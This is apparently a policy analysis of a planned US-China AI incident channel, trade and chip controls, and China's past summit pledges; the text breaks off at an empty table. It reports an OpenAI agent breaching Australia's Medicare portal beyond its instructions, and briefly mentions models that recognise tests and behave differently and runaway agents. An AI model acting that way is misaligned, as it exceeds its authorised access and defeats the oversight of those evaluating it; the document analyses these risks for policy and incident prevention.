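The Chinese wish list appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific questions in November. The article suggested three topics:

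- a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report
- a place for AI in wider exchanges, so that more countries have a say.

The second topic goes further than anything American officials have proposed in public, because it includes consequences for staying silent. The third conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington also had a narrower idea of incidents and, according to Stan, had proposed alerts for those that count as national security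 threats.

In his November speech, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans hoped to work with China there on building the incident channel, which suggests the channel was not yet operating.

The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, named any participants or published a result. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as set for November and mentioned no outcome. Bessent and He may have talked about AI in Shenzhen without publicity, and, following the New York precedent, they could count part of a trade meeting as the promised exchange. Without such a claim from either side, the governments most likely missed their own deadline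 or met it only nominally.

### What counts as an incident

Officials could define an incident by the harm it does, but early on they may not know how much harm it has done. They could instead list types of event, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, but new models will do things that are not on the list.

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, use a more flexible test. A government asks four questions about an outbreak, such as whether it is unusual and whether it might spread abroad, and must report if the answer to any two is yes. A version for AI might ask:

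1. Did the system act outside its instructions?
2. Did it affect computers or people in the other country?
3. Could the other government mistake the event for an attack?
4. Is the system still active, or could the same thing easily happen again?

Under this test, bad medical advice from a chatbot to citizens of its own country would not normally qualify. A criminal's use of an American model to attack a Chinese bank would qualify, even if the model simply followed instructions. This fits Bessent's view, reported by EconoTimes, that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models.

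A low reporting threshold would bring in many trivial reports, and the people receiving them might stop reading carefully. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by Godek and Elmgren from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offers a way to avoid this. It proposes a standing body through which the two countries would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and incidents, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Minor events could go into the routine exchange, leaving the urgent channel for the few that might cause a crisis.

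### Who reports, how fast and to whom

The company running an AI system will usually learn of an accident first. It would have to tell its own government, which would then alert the other government. Each step takes time, and existing laws set very different deadlines for reporting incidents to the government. A California law passed in 2025 gave developers of frontier models 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Chinese rules that took effect that November gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident and gave most other network operators four hours.

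Speed matters partly because a report is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. A government that had ordered an intrusion would hardly ever give away one that was still secret. Return to the invented case of an intrusion with a 0.4 chance of being deliberate, where the victim retaliates above 0.3. Suppose only 2% of guilty governments would report an undiscovered intrusion, against 60% of innocent ones. After such a report, the victim's belief in an attack falls to

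(0.4 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.60) = 0.008 / 0.368 ≈ 0.02

With a bare denial after the discovery, it stayed at 0.36. An early warning can therefore prevent retaliation even if it comes with no evidence.

The same numbers show a danger in having a channel. If the victim finds the intrusion itself and has received no report, its belief that the other government is guilty rises to 0.392 / 0.632, or about 0.62. The channel makes silence look like a sign of guilt, which it wasn't before, even though the other government may not have heard from the company.

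Under a sensible rule, the first alert would be due within, say, 24 hours of the company discovering the incident. The alert would need to state only what happened, which systems were affected, whether the AI was still active and whom to call. A fuller report could follow within two weeks. Requiring a complete explanation at the start would encourage officials to wait.

The alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. Chinese officers have left American calls unanswered in past crises, probably in part because they had no permission to speak. An AI channel could avoid some of these failures by connecting technical offices, such as the national teams that respond to cyberattacks, and letting their duty staff acknowledge an alert and pass on technical details without political approval. Leaders would still decide whom to blame and whether to retaliate. Godek and Elmgren propose using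 existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

They model the whole body on the 1998 maritime agreement. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan, so a similar AI body would need an agreement that alerts continue even if the meetings stop.

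### Evidence and dishonest reports

A government could abuse the channel by describing a deliberate operation as an accident, blaming the other side's AI for its own failure, or inventing an incident to see what the other side reveals in reply. The other side can check many of these claims against its own records. If Washington says that an AI agent entered a Chinese server at 2 a.m. and copied 40 files, the server's logs should show the same entry time and the same number of files.

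Useful evidence would include times, network addresses, the files the agent opened, the commands it issued and the task its user gave it. The task is the most informative because it helps show intent, but it is also the easiest to forge. An agent looking for public health statistics may enter a protected database by accident, while one that went straight to the medical records of senior officials was probably instructed to.

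Companies can make forgery harder with a standard cryptographic method:

1. Every day, the company computes a short digital fingerprint of its agents' records and deposits it with a third party, while keeping the records private.
2. After an incident, it hands over the part of the records that concerns it.
3. The other government recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the deposited one. If someone has changed the records since, the two will not match.

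With a suitable version of this method, the company can prove that one part of its records is genuine without showing the rest, but not that the records were honest or complete when it made them. An intelligence agency planning a disguised attack could prepare false records, but it would have to do so before knowing what the victim would find.

Punishment for a false report is harder to arrange, because no court has authority over both governments. In practice, the penalty would be that the other side stops believing reports sent through the channel. A joint review after each serious incident, the last of Godek and Elmgren's functions, would at least let the injured side ask questions. The health regulations also let the World Health Organization ask a government about an outbreak it heard of elsewhere, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A similar right to ask would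 help when a company or an official has kept quiet about an incident.

### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

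Suppose the portal had belonged to China's National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance. In June, the AI dialogue had not met and the channel did not exist. Under the September texts, a US body would presumably have to notify a Chinese one, but neither text identifies either body or sets a deadline. A working system would need something like the following steps.

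| Step | Who acts | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company reports | OpenAI tells the US government | Which office receives the report, and whether the law requires it |
| 2. The US government assesses | That office decides whether the breach qualifies | Whether minor harm rules it out |
| 3. Washington alerts Beijing | A US contact point calls a Chinese one | Which offices, and how soon |
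| 4. Beijing tells the victim | The Chinese contact point informs the health insurance agency | Whether security officials would hold the alert back |
| 5. The two sides investigate | OpenAI supplies records through Washington, and China compares them with its own | What each side may withhold |

The American proposal to cover national security threats might have excluded this breach because it did so little damage. The four-question test would include it because the agent entered a foreign government's system, Chinese officials could easily have suspected American spies, and the agent acted outside its instructions, assuming nobody told it to break in.

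The delay would have been the larger problem. At least nine weeks passed between June and September, compared with a day or two in any reasonable design. If Chinese technicians had found the intrusion in July and traced it to an American company, Beijing would have asked Washington for an explanation. American officials who had heard nothing from OpenAI might have truthfully replied that they knew of no such incident. When the truth came out in September, Beijing would have had good reason to think they had lied and to discount their next denial.

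Australia is an American ally and could treat the breach as a company's failure. China would have found that explanation harder to believe. If a Chinese agent had entered an American health database, Washington would probably have been just as suspicious, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

### Three objections

#### Reports expose weaknesses

Reporting an incident shows a rival what an AI system can do and where its safeguards failed. China might learn that a new American model can defeat a certain kind of security. In a case like the Medicare breach, however, the reporting country already knows how its agent got in, so the victim's weakness is exposed even without a report. A report at least lets the victim fix it. Governments can also limit the first alert to the incident's effects and describe the method only if the victim asks.

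The objection is much stronger when the incident involves a military or intelligence system. Neither government will explain how a secret hacking tool escaped, and either might report the accident as a civilian one or not report it at all. The channel will therefore work best for commercial AI.

#### Companies hold the facts

Governments can report only the incidents they know about. The US government could require AI companies to report foreign incidents within a day, which it has so far been reluctant to do, or rely on voluntary reports. Voluntary reporting works least well when a company fears lawsuits or losing customers, so a promise not to use an early report against the company that made it would help. Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in the subgroups, where they could explain the technical facts directly.

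Open models are a harder case because their developers have no record of what other people's copies do. If a criminal in a third country ran one of Moonshot AI's open models on a rented server, for example, Moonshot would have no logs to give Beijing. The governments might still use the channel to tell each other that neither was responsible, but they would have to look for proof together.

#### Safety methods can pass on capabilities

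To test whether a model can break into a power station's network, testers must build realistic tasks and find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability. A rival could train its own models on those tasks. Explaining how a safeguard detects misuse also helps people who want to evade it.

The nuclear powers have faced this problem. In the 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, partly because they hoped Moscow would adopt them. When China reportedly asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington refused because the engineering details, unlike the general idea, might have revealed too much about American weapon designs.

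### What the two sides could compare

A similar line is possible for the testing practices that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange.

| Fairly safe to share | Better kept back |
|---|---|
| The kinds of danger each side tests for | The test tasks themselves, especially for hacking and biological weapons |
| How testers decide that a result is reliable | Prompts and tools that bring out dangerous abilities |
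| Signs that a model recognises a test and behaves differently | Exact details of how safeguards detect misuse |
| Steps for shutting down a runaway agent | Unrepaired software flaws that a model has found |
| Results for models that anyone can download | Results for unreleased models |

Discussing even the items in the left-hand column carries some risk, because a government that tells a rival which dangers it tests for also reveals which ones it neglects. But Chinese and American researchers already publish much of this material, so officials would add little risk by talking about it. They would mainly learn how the other government interprets the same results.

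According to AI Safety China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggested narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In a parallel exercise, the two governments would respond separately to the same invented incident and then compare their responses. They could use the Medicare breach as the scenario. They would find out whom each side calls and how long the call takes, without revealing anything about a current model. They could also test the same downloadable model separately and see whether they agree on how dangerous it is.

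Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel operates only after something has gone wrong. He considers American policy an obstacle, and Washington does leave pre-release testing to the companies. China can order its companies to test, but outsiders cannot confirm that they did it properly.

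## How does the rivalry over trade and chips limit the talks?

While the United States and China discuss AI risk, each restricts exports the other needs. Washington limits sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Beijing limits exports of rare earths and magnets. A truce holds back many of their tariffs and newer restrictions until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily stop as well.

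### What each side can withhold

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, and restricted the equipment China would need to make its own. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the rules "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Under them, Washington also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so TSMC needs American permission to make such chips for Chinese customers.

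China's strength is in materials. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to shut a Chicago car plant for several days for lack of magnets.

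| | American controls on chips | Chinese controls on minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Chinese AI companies and chipmakers | Makers of cars, electronics and weapons |
| Speed | Months or years, as models and factories fall behind | Weeks, as stocks run out |
| Ways around them | Chinese chips, smuggling, renting chips abroad | New mines and refineries, which take years to build |

Beijing can make the stronger threat in a short dispute, while the American controls matter more to who leads in AI over several years. Both countries lose leverage as they use it, because each restriction gives the other country another reason to find a substitute.

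### From tariffs of 145% to a truce

American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, and China's on American goods reached 125%. In Geneva that May, each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called the result the first joint statement on trade in many years.

The dispute then moved to export controls. Washington complained that China was issuing rare earth licences too slowly and restricted sales of chip design software. It lifted those restrictions once Beijing promised to issue licences faster. In late September Washington extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Beijing answered on 9 October with rules that would have required licences for some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened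 an additional 100% tariff.

In Busan three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both sets of new rules for a year, along with some tariffs. The American blacklist rule was a security measure, and US officials had usually said that such measures were not negotiable. Beijing could reasonably conclude that threatening rare earth supplies could get them changed.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, Bessent announced a two-month extension. Bessent said he had met with He Lifeng to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

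AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing agreed to suspend several trade restrictions until January, including an extra 24% tariff on American goods, some controls on critical minerals, port fees on American-linked ships, and measures against 27 American companies. A 10% tariff stays in place. If the truce lapses, all the suspended restrictions could return at once, less than four weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.

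The truce could also fail before then. American courts struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025, and his administration intends to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act. China's tariff commission says it will adjust its own tariffs in response. Washington would probably describe the new duties as replacements, but Beijing could call them an escalation.

### The two boards

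At the Beijing summit in May, the presidents created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The first manages trade in "non-sensitive goods", and the second is a forum for the governments to discuss investment. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted after the summit that nobody had said when the boards would start work or which goods counted as non-sensitive.

The Board of Trade has since produced a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way. ABC News' *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (2026) reports that the plan covers 1,619 American items, including farm goods, coal and medical equipment, and 77 categories of Chinese goods, such as fireworks, tableware and footballs. The plan appears to matter much more to American exporters. Based on trade figures in the same report, $30 billion is about a quarter of annual American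 exports to China at this year's pace, but only about 7% of Chinese exports to the United States.

The tariff cuts are not yet in force. Human Events' *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026) quotes the September announcement as a "consensus on recommendations", and the governments still had to settle the plan in November. The board held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November. The Board of Investment does not seem to have announced any results.

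The plan leaves out chips, electric vehicles and batteries, the goods the two countries compete over hardest. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that starting with something easy such as farm trade could build trust. It may well build trust among trade officials, but lower tariffs on Christmas ornaments are little evidence that either government would show restraint over AI. A board limited to non-sensitive goods also cannot settle disputes over export controls. Those go to the presidents, or to Bessent and He, who also run the AI dialogue.

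### The case of the H200

Nvidia's H200 is a powerful AI chip, though a generation behind the company's best. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case.

Beijing was slow to accept the chips. In January Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents the chips were not permitted. It later reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. In November, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders". This is the US account, and it suits Bessent to suggest that the administration is conceding little. Beijing does not seem to have published any figures.

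Bessent attributes this to China's desire to build its own chips, although he thinks the country is "probably many years behind". His explanation fits the aims of China's security hawks and the Fudan researchers' objection to conditional approval.

But Chinese companies may also have had better options. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries. A company that can get newer chips in these ways has less reason to apply for an H200.

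New American limits on renting should help show which of these explanations matters more. If Chinese companies lose that option and still order few H200s, Beijing's push for self-reliance is probably the main cause. If orders rise, access to alternatives such as renting mattered more.

The American priority is clearer. The administration will sell China a second-best chip for revenue, and perhaps to keep Chinese developers using American technology, but it withholds the best ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that even these sales help China develop better frontier models. Washington is therefore drawing criticism at home, and possibly weakening its lead, for a concession that Beijing has hardly used. Offering more H200s would be unlikely to gain much from China in the AI talks.

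### A new chip rule on the day of the summit

American rules had long covered shipping chips to China much more clearly than using them over the internet. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this "cloud loophole", according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate had not acted on it by November.

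The Commerce Department then issued a rule of its own. It filed the text on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries.
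- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American-owned companies.
- Data centres already serving such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold for "large" is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies to more than roughly 760 of them. A small company renting a few servers would stay below the limit, but a developer training a frontier model would exceed it many times over.

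A scandal in Washington probably explains the timing of the new chip rule better than any plan to pressure Xi. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, but he had returned by early December. The allegations remain unproven. Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped write the chip restriction while he led the American side of the AI dialogue.

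Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back during the earlier delay to avoid a "blow up" with China, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Trump also said he understood both sides. If he was right about Lutnick, the wish for good relations had weakened an export control that no one had yet bargained away at a summit.

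### What happened in Shenzhen

Beijing protested immediately. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

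Two days later Xi met Trump as planned and they discussed AI. Bessent reported the understanding on human involvement in military decisions and said competition over AI would not affect it. The following week, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

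A serious dispute over chips did not stop the presidents from talking about AI risks. This is evidence that the two subjects can be kept apart, but doing so was easier in this case because Xi was hosting a regional summit and wanted the trade truce extended. The general principle and friendly language that survived were also easy to keep. The AI exchange promised for November seems to have lapsed, though nobody has publicly blamed the chip rule.

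The coming months will be a harder test. The truce expires on 10 January, and the deadline for data centres follows about five weeks later. If Chinese companies then lose access to chips they are using now, Beijing will have a specific harm to respond to and no upcoming summit to give it a reason to hold back.

### Keeping the subjects apart or trading them

People who want to keep AI risk talks separate from trade can point to how often trade talks break down. If there were a 30% chance each year of a dispute serious enough to halt trade talks, an incident channel that stopped whenever they did would have only about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of getting through three years without a break. It would also be most likely to fail when relations were bad, which is when a government is quickest to mistake an accident for an attack.

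After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States cut grain sales and shelved a nuclear arms treaty, but American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting under their 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions regardless of the dispute over grain. The United States and China have a similar reason to share alerts about runaway AI agents, because each side benefits from them even without concessions in return.

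The argument for trading the subjects is that some useful agreements will never happen on their own. The invented values below show why.

| Agreement | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| China lets outsiders check its frontier models | +3 | −2 |
| The United States relaxes a chip control | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

China would refuse the first agreement and the United States the second, but both gain from the combination. Chips are also hard to separate from AI, since the number of chips a developer has largely determines what it can train. If Washington proposes safety cooperation while cutting off computing power, Chinese negotiators may suspect that safety is an excuse for holding China back.

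The bargain would be hard to enforce. China could turn inspectors away the day after the chips arrived and still use the chips for years. Washington could release the chips in stages, as long as the checks continued, but the Fudan researchers expect Beijing to reject that kind of conditional approval. Threats are also a problem, because if withholding rare earths brings relief from chip controls, China has a reason to do it again and Washington has a reason to look for leverage of its own.

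These arguments apply to different kinds of agreement. The incident channel and the military crisis lines require no concessions in return, and the governments should protect them from trade disputes. Inspections or limits on frontier models would require much more of China, and probably have little chance unless Washington offers concessions on chips. Trump has ruled out joint limits for now, so Washington would gain little by offering those concessions this winter.

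### The cost to other countries

Bargaining between Washington and Beijing often decides matters for countries that have no part in it. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts. The deal in Busan provided for those exports to resume, although no Europeans took part in the talks. South Korea is in a similar position because China has suspended its sanctions on five American-linked units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, only for as long as the truce lasts.

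The Netherlands and Japan make many of the machines that advanced chip factories need. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how Washington exempted such countries from some rules if they adopted matching controls. Senators now want to compel them to match American restrictions. Their companies lose Chinese sales when they comply, and those losses may achieve nothing if an American president later relaxes the controls in return for soybean purchases or a calm summit.

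Much of the burden of the November rule falls on Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for a new data centre must now get a licence, while an American-owned competitor nearby may not need one. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". The United States needs Malaysia and Singapore to cooperate because their officials can inspect servers and shipping records that American investigators cannot easily reach.

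Taiwan has the most to lose if the two governments start trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another. WPLG's *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) reported that Xi went into the September summit seeking a halt to American arms sales to the island. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales, but Trump has since called a pending package a negotiating chip. A negotiator who wanted AI inspections or cheaper rare earths might find it easier to offer a postponed arms sale than a chip licence, because Congress and American companies would notice the licence sooner.

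## Have earlier summit promises been kept?

China has generally kept the summit promises that required little sacrifice, and has broken, missed or delayed most of those that required more. After a promise in 2018, Chinese fentanyl almost stopped reaching the United States directly, and China is now buying American soybeans as agreed. But it put missiles on islands that Xi had said China did not intend to militarise, and it bought far less than it promised in a 2020 trade deal. A 2015 pledge on hacking is harder to judge.

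### The hacking pledge of 2015

Barack Obama and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also lists timely replies to requests for help with cybercrime, a high-level dialogue twice a year, and a hotline for requests that ran into problems. Both sides still accepted spying for national security, but neither president said what separated this from commercial theft. Obama told reporters the test was whether words were "followed by actions" (The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015)).

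The best public measurements came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company followed 72 groups that it believed to be Chinese and counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

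FireEye could see only part of the hacking, mainly on its customers' networks, and may have missed the most skilled hackers. Victims also often take months to discover an intrusion, so any such count will be too low for its last few months. But these problems can't easily explain a fall of more than 90%, and American officials later agreed that attacks had dropped.

### What reduced the hacking?

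The order of events rules out some explanations for the start of the decline:

- **February 2014:** Xi takes charge of a new group on internet security and begins to centralise China's cyber operations.
- **May 2014:** The US Justice Department charges five PLA officers with hacking American companies.
- **Mid-2014:** Intrusions begin to fall.
- **August 2015:** American newspapers report that Obama is preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.
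- **September 2015:** Obama and Xi announce the pledge.
- **December 2015:** Xi reorganises the PLA and moves its cyber units into a new force.

The fall began more than a year before the pledge, the sanctions threat and the main military reorganisation, so none of them could have started it. The criminal charges fit the timing best, though Xi's earlier reforms and his campaign against corruption could also have contributed by stopping officers from hacking for private profit.

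China probably made the pledge because of the sanctions threat. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of its most senior security officials, to negotiate shortly before Xi's visit, and the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the threat "seemed to have worked". FireEye also saw a further dip just before the visit and suspected that Beijing had arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

Reorganisation alone would not explain why some hackers changed targets. One group in FireEye's study broke into several American organisations up to 2014, then left them alone but went on to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan. The group could clearly still operate, so someone had probably decided that American targets were no longer worth the trouble.

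The restraint lasted about three years, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, after which several security companies reported new Chinese attacks on American firms. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of positioning systems. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that attacks had nonetheless dropped "dramatically" since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported.

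The administration had a motive to find violations in 2018, because the US Trade Representative was using Chinese hacking to justify tariffs. That April, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, had found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the pledge. The pledge's wording made a breach hard to prove. FireEye often saw hackers take things such as navigation technology, which an army or a company could use equally well.

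Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for replacing easily detected military hackers with stealthier ones from its Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided during the trade war that it had little left to gain by complying. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, adds that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal understanding that ended when Obama left office. Consistent with this, the dialogue met three times under Obama, while the Trump administration's replacement met only once, in October 2017.

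The pledge therefore probably did little to start the fall in hacking, but may have helped prolong it. It also had some influence on the G20, which adopted nearly the same wording two months later.

### The Spratly Islands

At the same news conference, Xi said that Chinese construction in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea, did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". China had been turning reefs there into large artificial islands since 2013. The White House did not include the statement in its list of the presidents' agreements.

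Satellite images made China's conduct fairly easy to follow. By 2016 it had installed short-range defensive weapons, and in early 2017 it built missile shelters. In spring 2018 AMTI, a CSIS project that studies satellite images of Asian waters, confirmed that Mischief Reef had military jamming equipment and found that military aircraft had now landed on all three of the largest bases. American intelligence sources told CNBC that China had also deployed missiles to all three that April. The anti-ship missiles had a range of up to 250 nautical miles. AMTI could not tell whether the missiles stayed after an exercise, because shelters hide them from satellites. In 2022 the US commander in the Pacific said that at least three bases held missiles and fighter aircraft (Wood, 2022, *China 'breaks pledge' on military bases in South China Sea*).

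Beijing denied breaking its word. It called the weapons "necessary national defense facilities" and said American patrols were the real militarisation. Xi's wording left room for this argument. As The Diplomat's *China’s New Missiles in the Spratlys May be a Turning Point* (2018) pointed out, an intention can change with circumstances, and Xi never said what counted as militarisation. But few people who heard him in 2015 would have expected long-range missiles less than three years later.

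The Diplomat also argued that the statement helped China build for several years without much interference. If so, Washington would have been better off with no promise. The United States imposed the main immediate penalty in 2018, after the bases were complete, by withdrawing China's invitation to a large naval exercise and inviting Vietnam, a rival claimant.

### Fentanyl

The drug promises have a much better record. When Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires in December 2018, China promised to control all forms of fentanyl as a single class. Previously, chemists could alter a molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal. The new controls took effect in 2019, and Beijing said it acted partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2021).

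Beijing kept its promise on fentanyl. China had been the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017, but after 2019 they found almost none coming straight from China. Traffickers found a way around this. Mexican cartels began making the drug themselves with Chinese chemicals, and American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising.

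After the Woodside summit, China resumed the cooperation on drugs that it had suspended in 2022. By mid-2025 it had controlled every fentanyl ingredient on the United Nations list. At the Busan summit that October, China promised to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America, and it then required export permits for 13 of them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that it added three more in May 2026. The total reached 18 two days before Xi arrived in Washington in September, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). Officials seem to have saved these steps for summits, so the meetings may have affected when China took them more than how many it took.

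The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) estimates that American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,393 in 2025. China deserves at most some of the credit, because the peak came before the Woodside summit, and wider access to treatment and to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, probably helped too. The US Drug Enforcement Administration says that some Chinese suppliers have become reluctant to sell controlled chemicals and that many Mexican producers may be struggling to get them. But the State Department described Chinese enforcement in 2025 as "uneven and opaque".

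Washington credited tariffs for Chinese cooperation, while Beijing said they had damaged it. Events in 2026 partly test these claims. In February the Supreme Court struck down Trump's fentanyl tariff, yet China added more controls in May and September. China could no longer have been acting to get that tariff removed, though it may have been trying to discourage replacements.

The two governments have also improved how they follow up. In January 2026 the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security set up a joint working group on drugs, according to CCTV. In May American investigators passed on information about two Chinese suspects, and in August police in Hebei and elsewhere arrested 21 people and seized chemicals that China did not yet control. The case took about three months from tip to arrests, though it concerned synthetic cannabis for American prisons, not fentanyl. Liu (2026) told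 a House committee in June that neither Biden's diplomacy nor Trump's tariffs had yet produced enforcement that was fully measurable and durable.

### The purchase targets of 2020

In January 2020 Trump signed a trade deal with Liu He, then China's vice premier. The deal grew out of the same Buenos Aires dinner as the first fentanyl promise. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels.

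China bought none of the extra US exports it had promised to buy on top of its earlier purchases. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the deal month by month, found that China bought a little under 60% of the total it had promised. Farm goods came closest to their target, at about 83%.

The pandemic disrupted travel and trade soon after the signing, and Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX aircraft. Both countries also kept most of their tariffs, which made American goods more expensive for Chinese buyers. However, the targets were so far above normal trade that China would probably have missed them even in good years. The agreement provided for regular reviews and allowed Washington to respond with new tariffs, but the Biden administration imposed none over the missed purchases.

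### The promises of 2025 and 2026 so far

China's newer commitments have produced an equally uneven record. The table shows results as of late November 2026.

| Subject | What China promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
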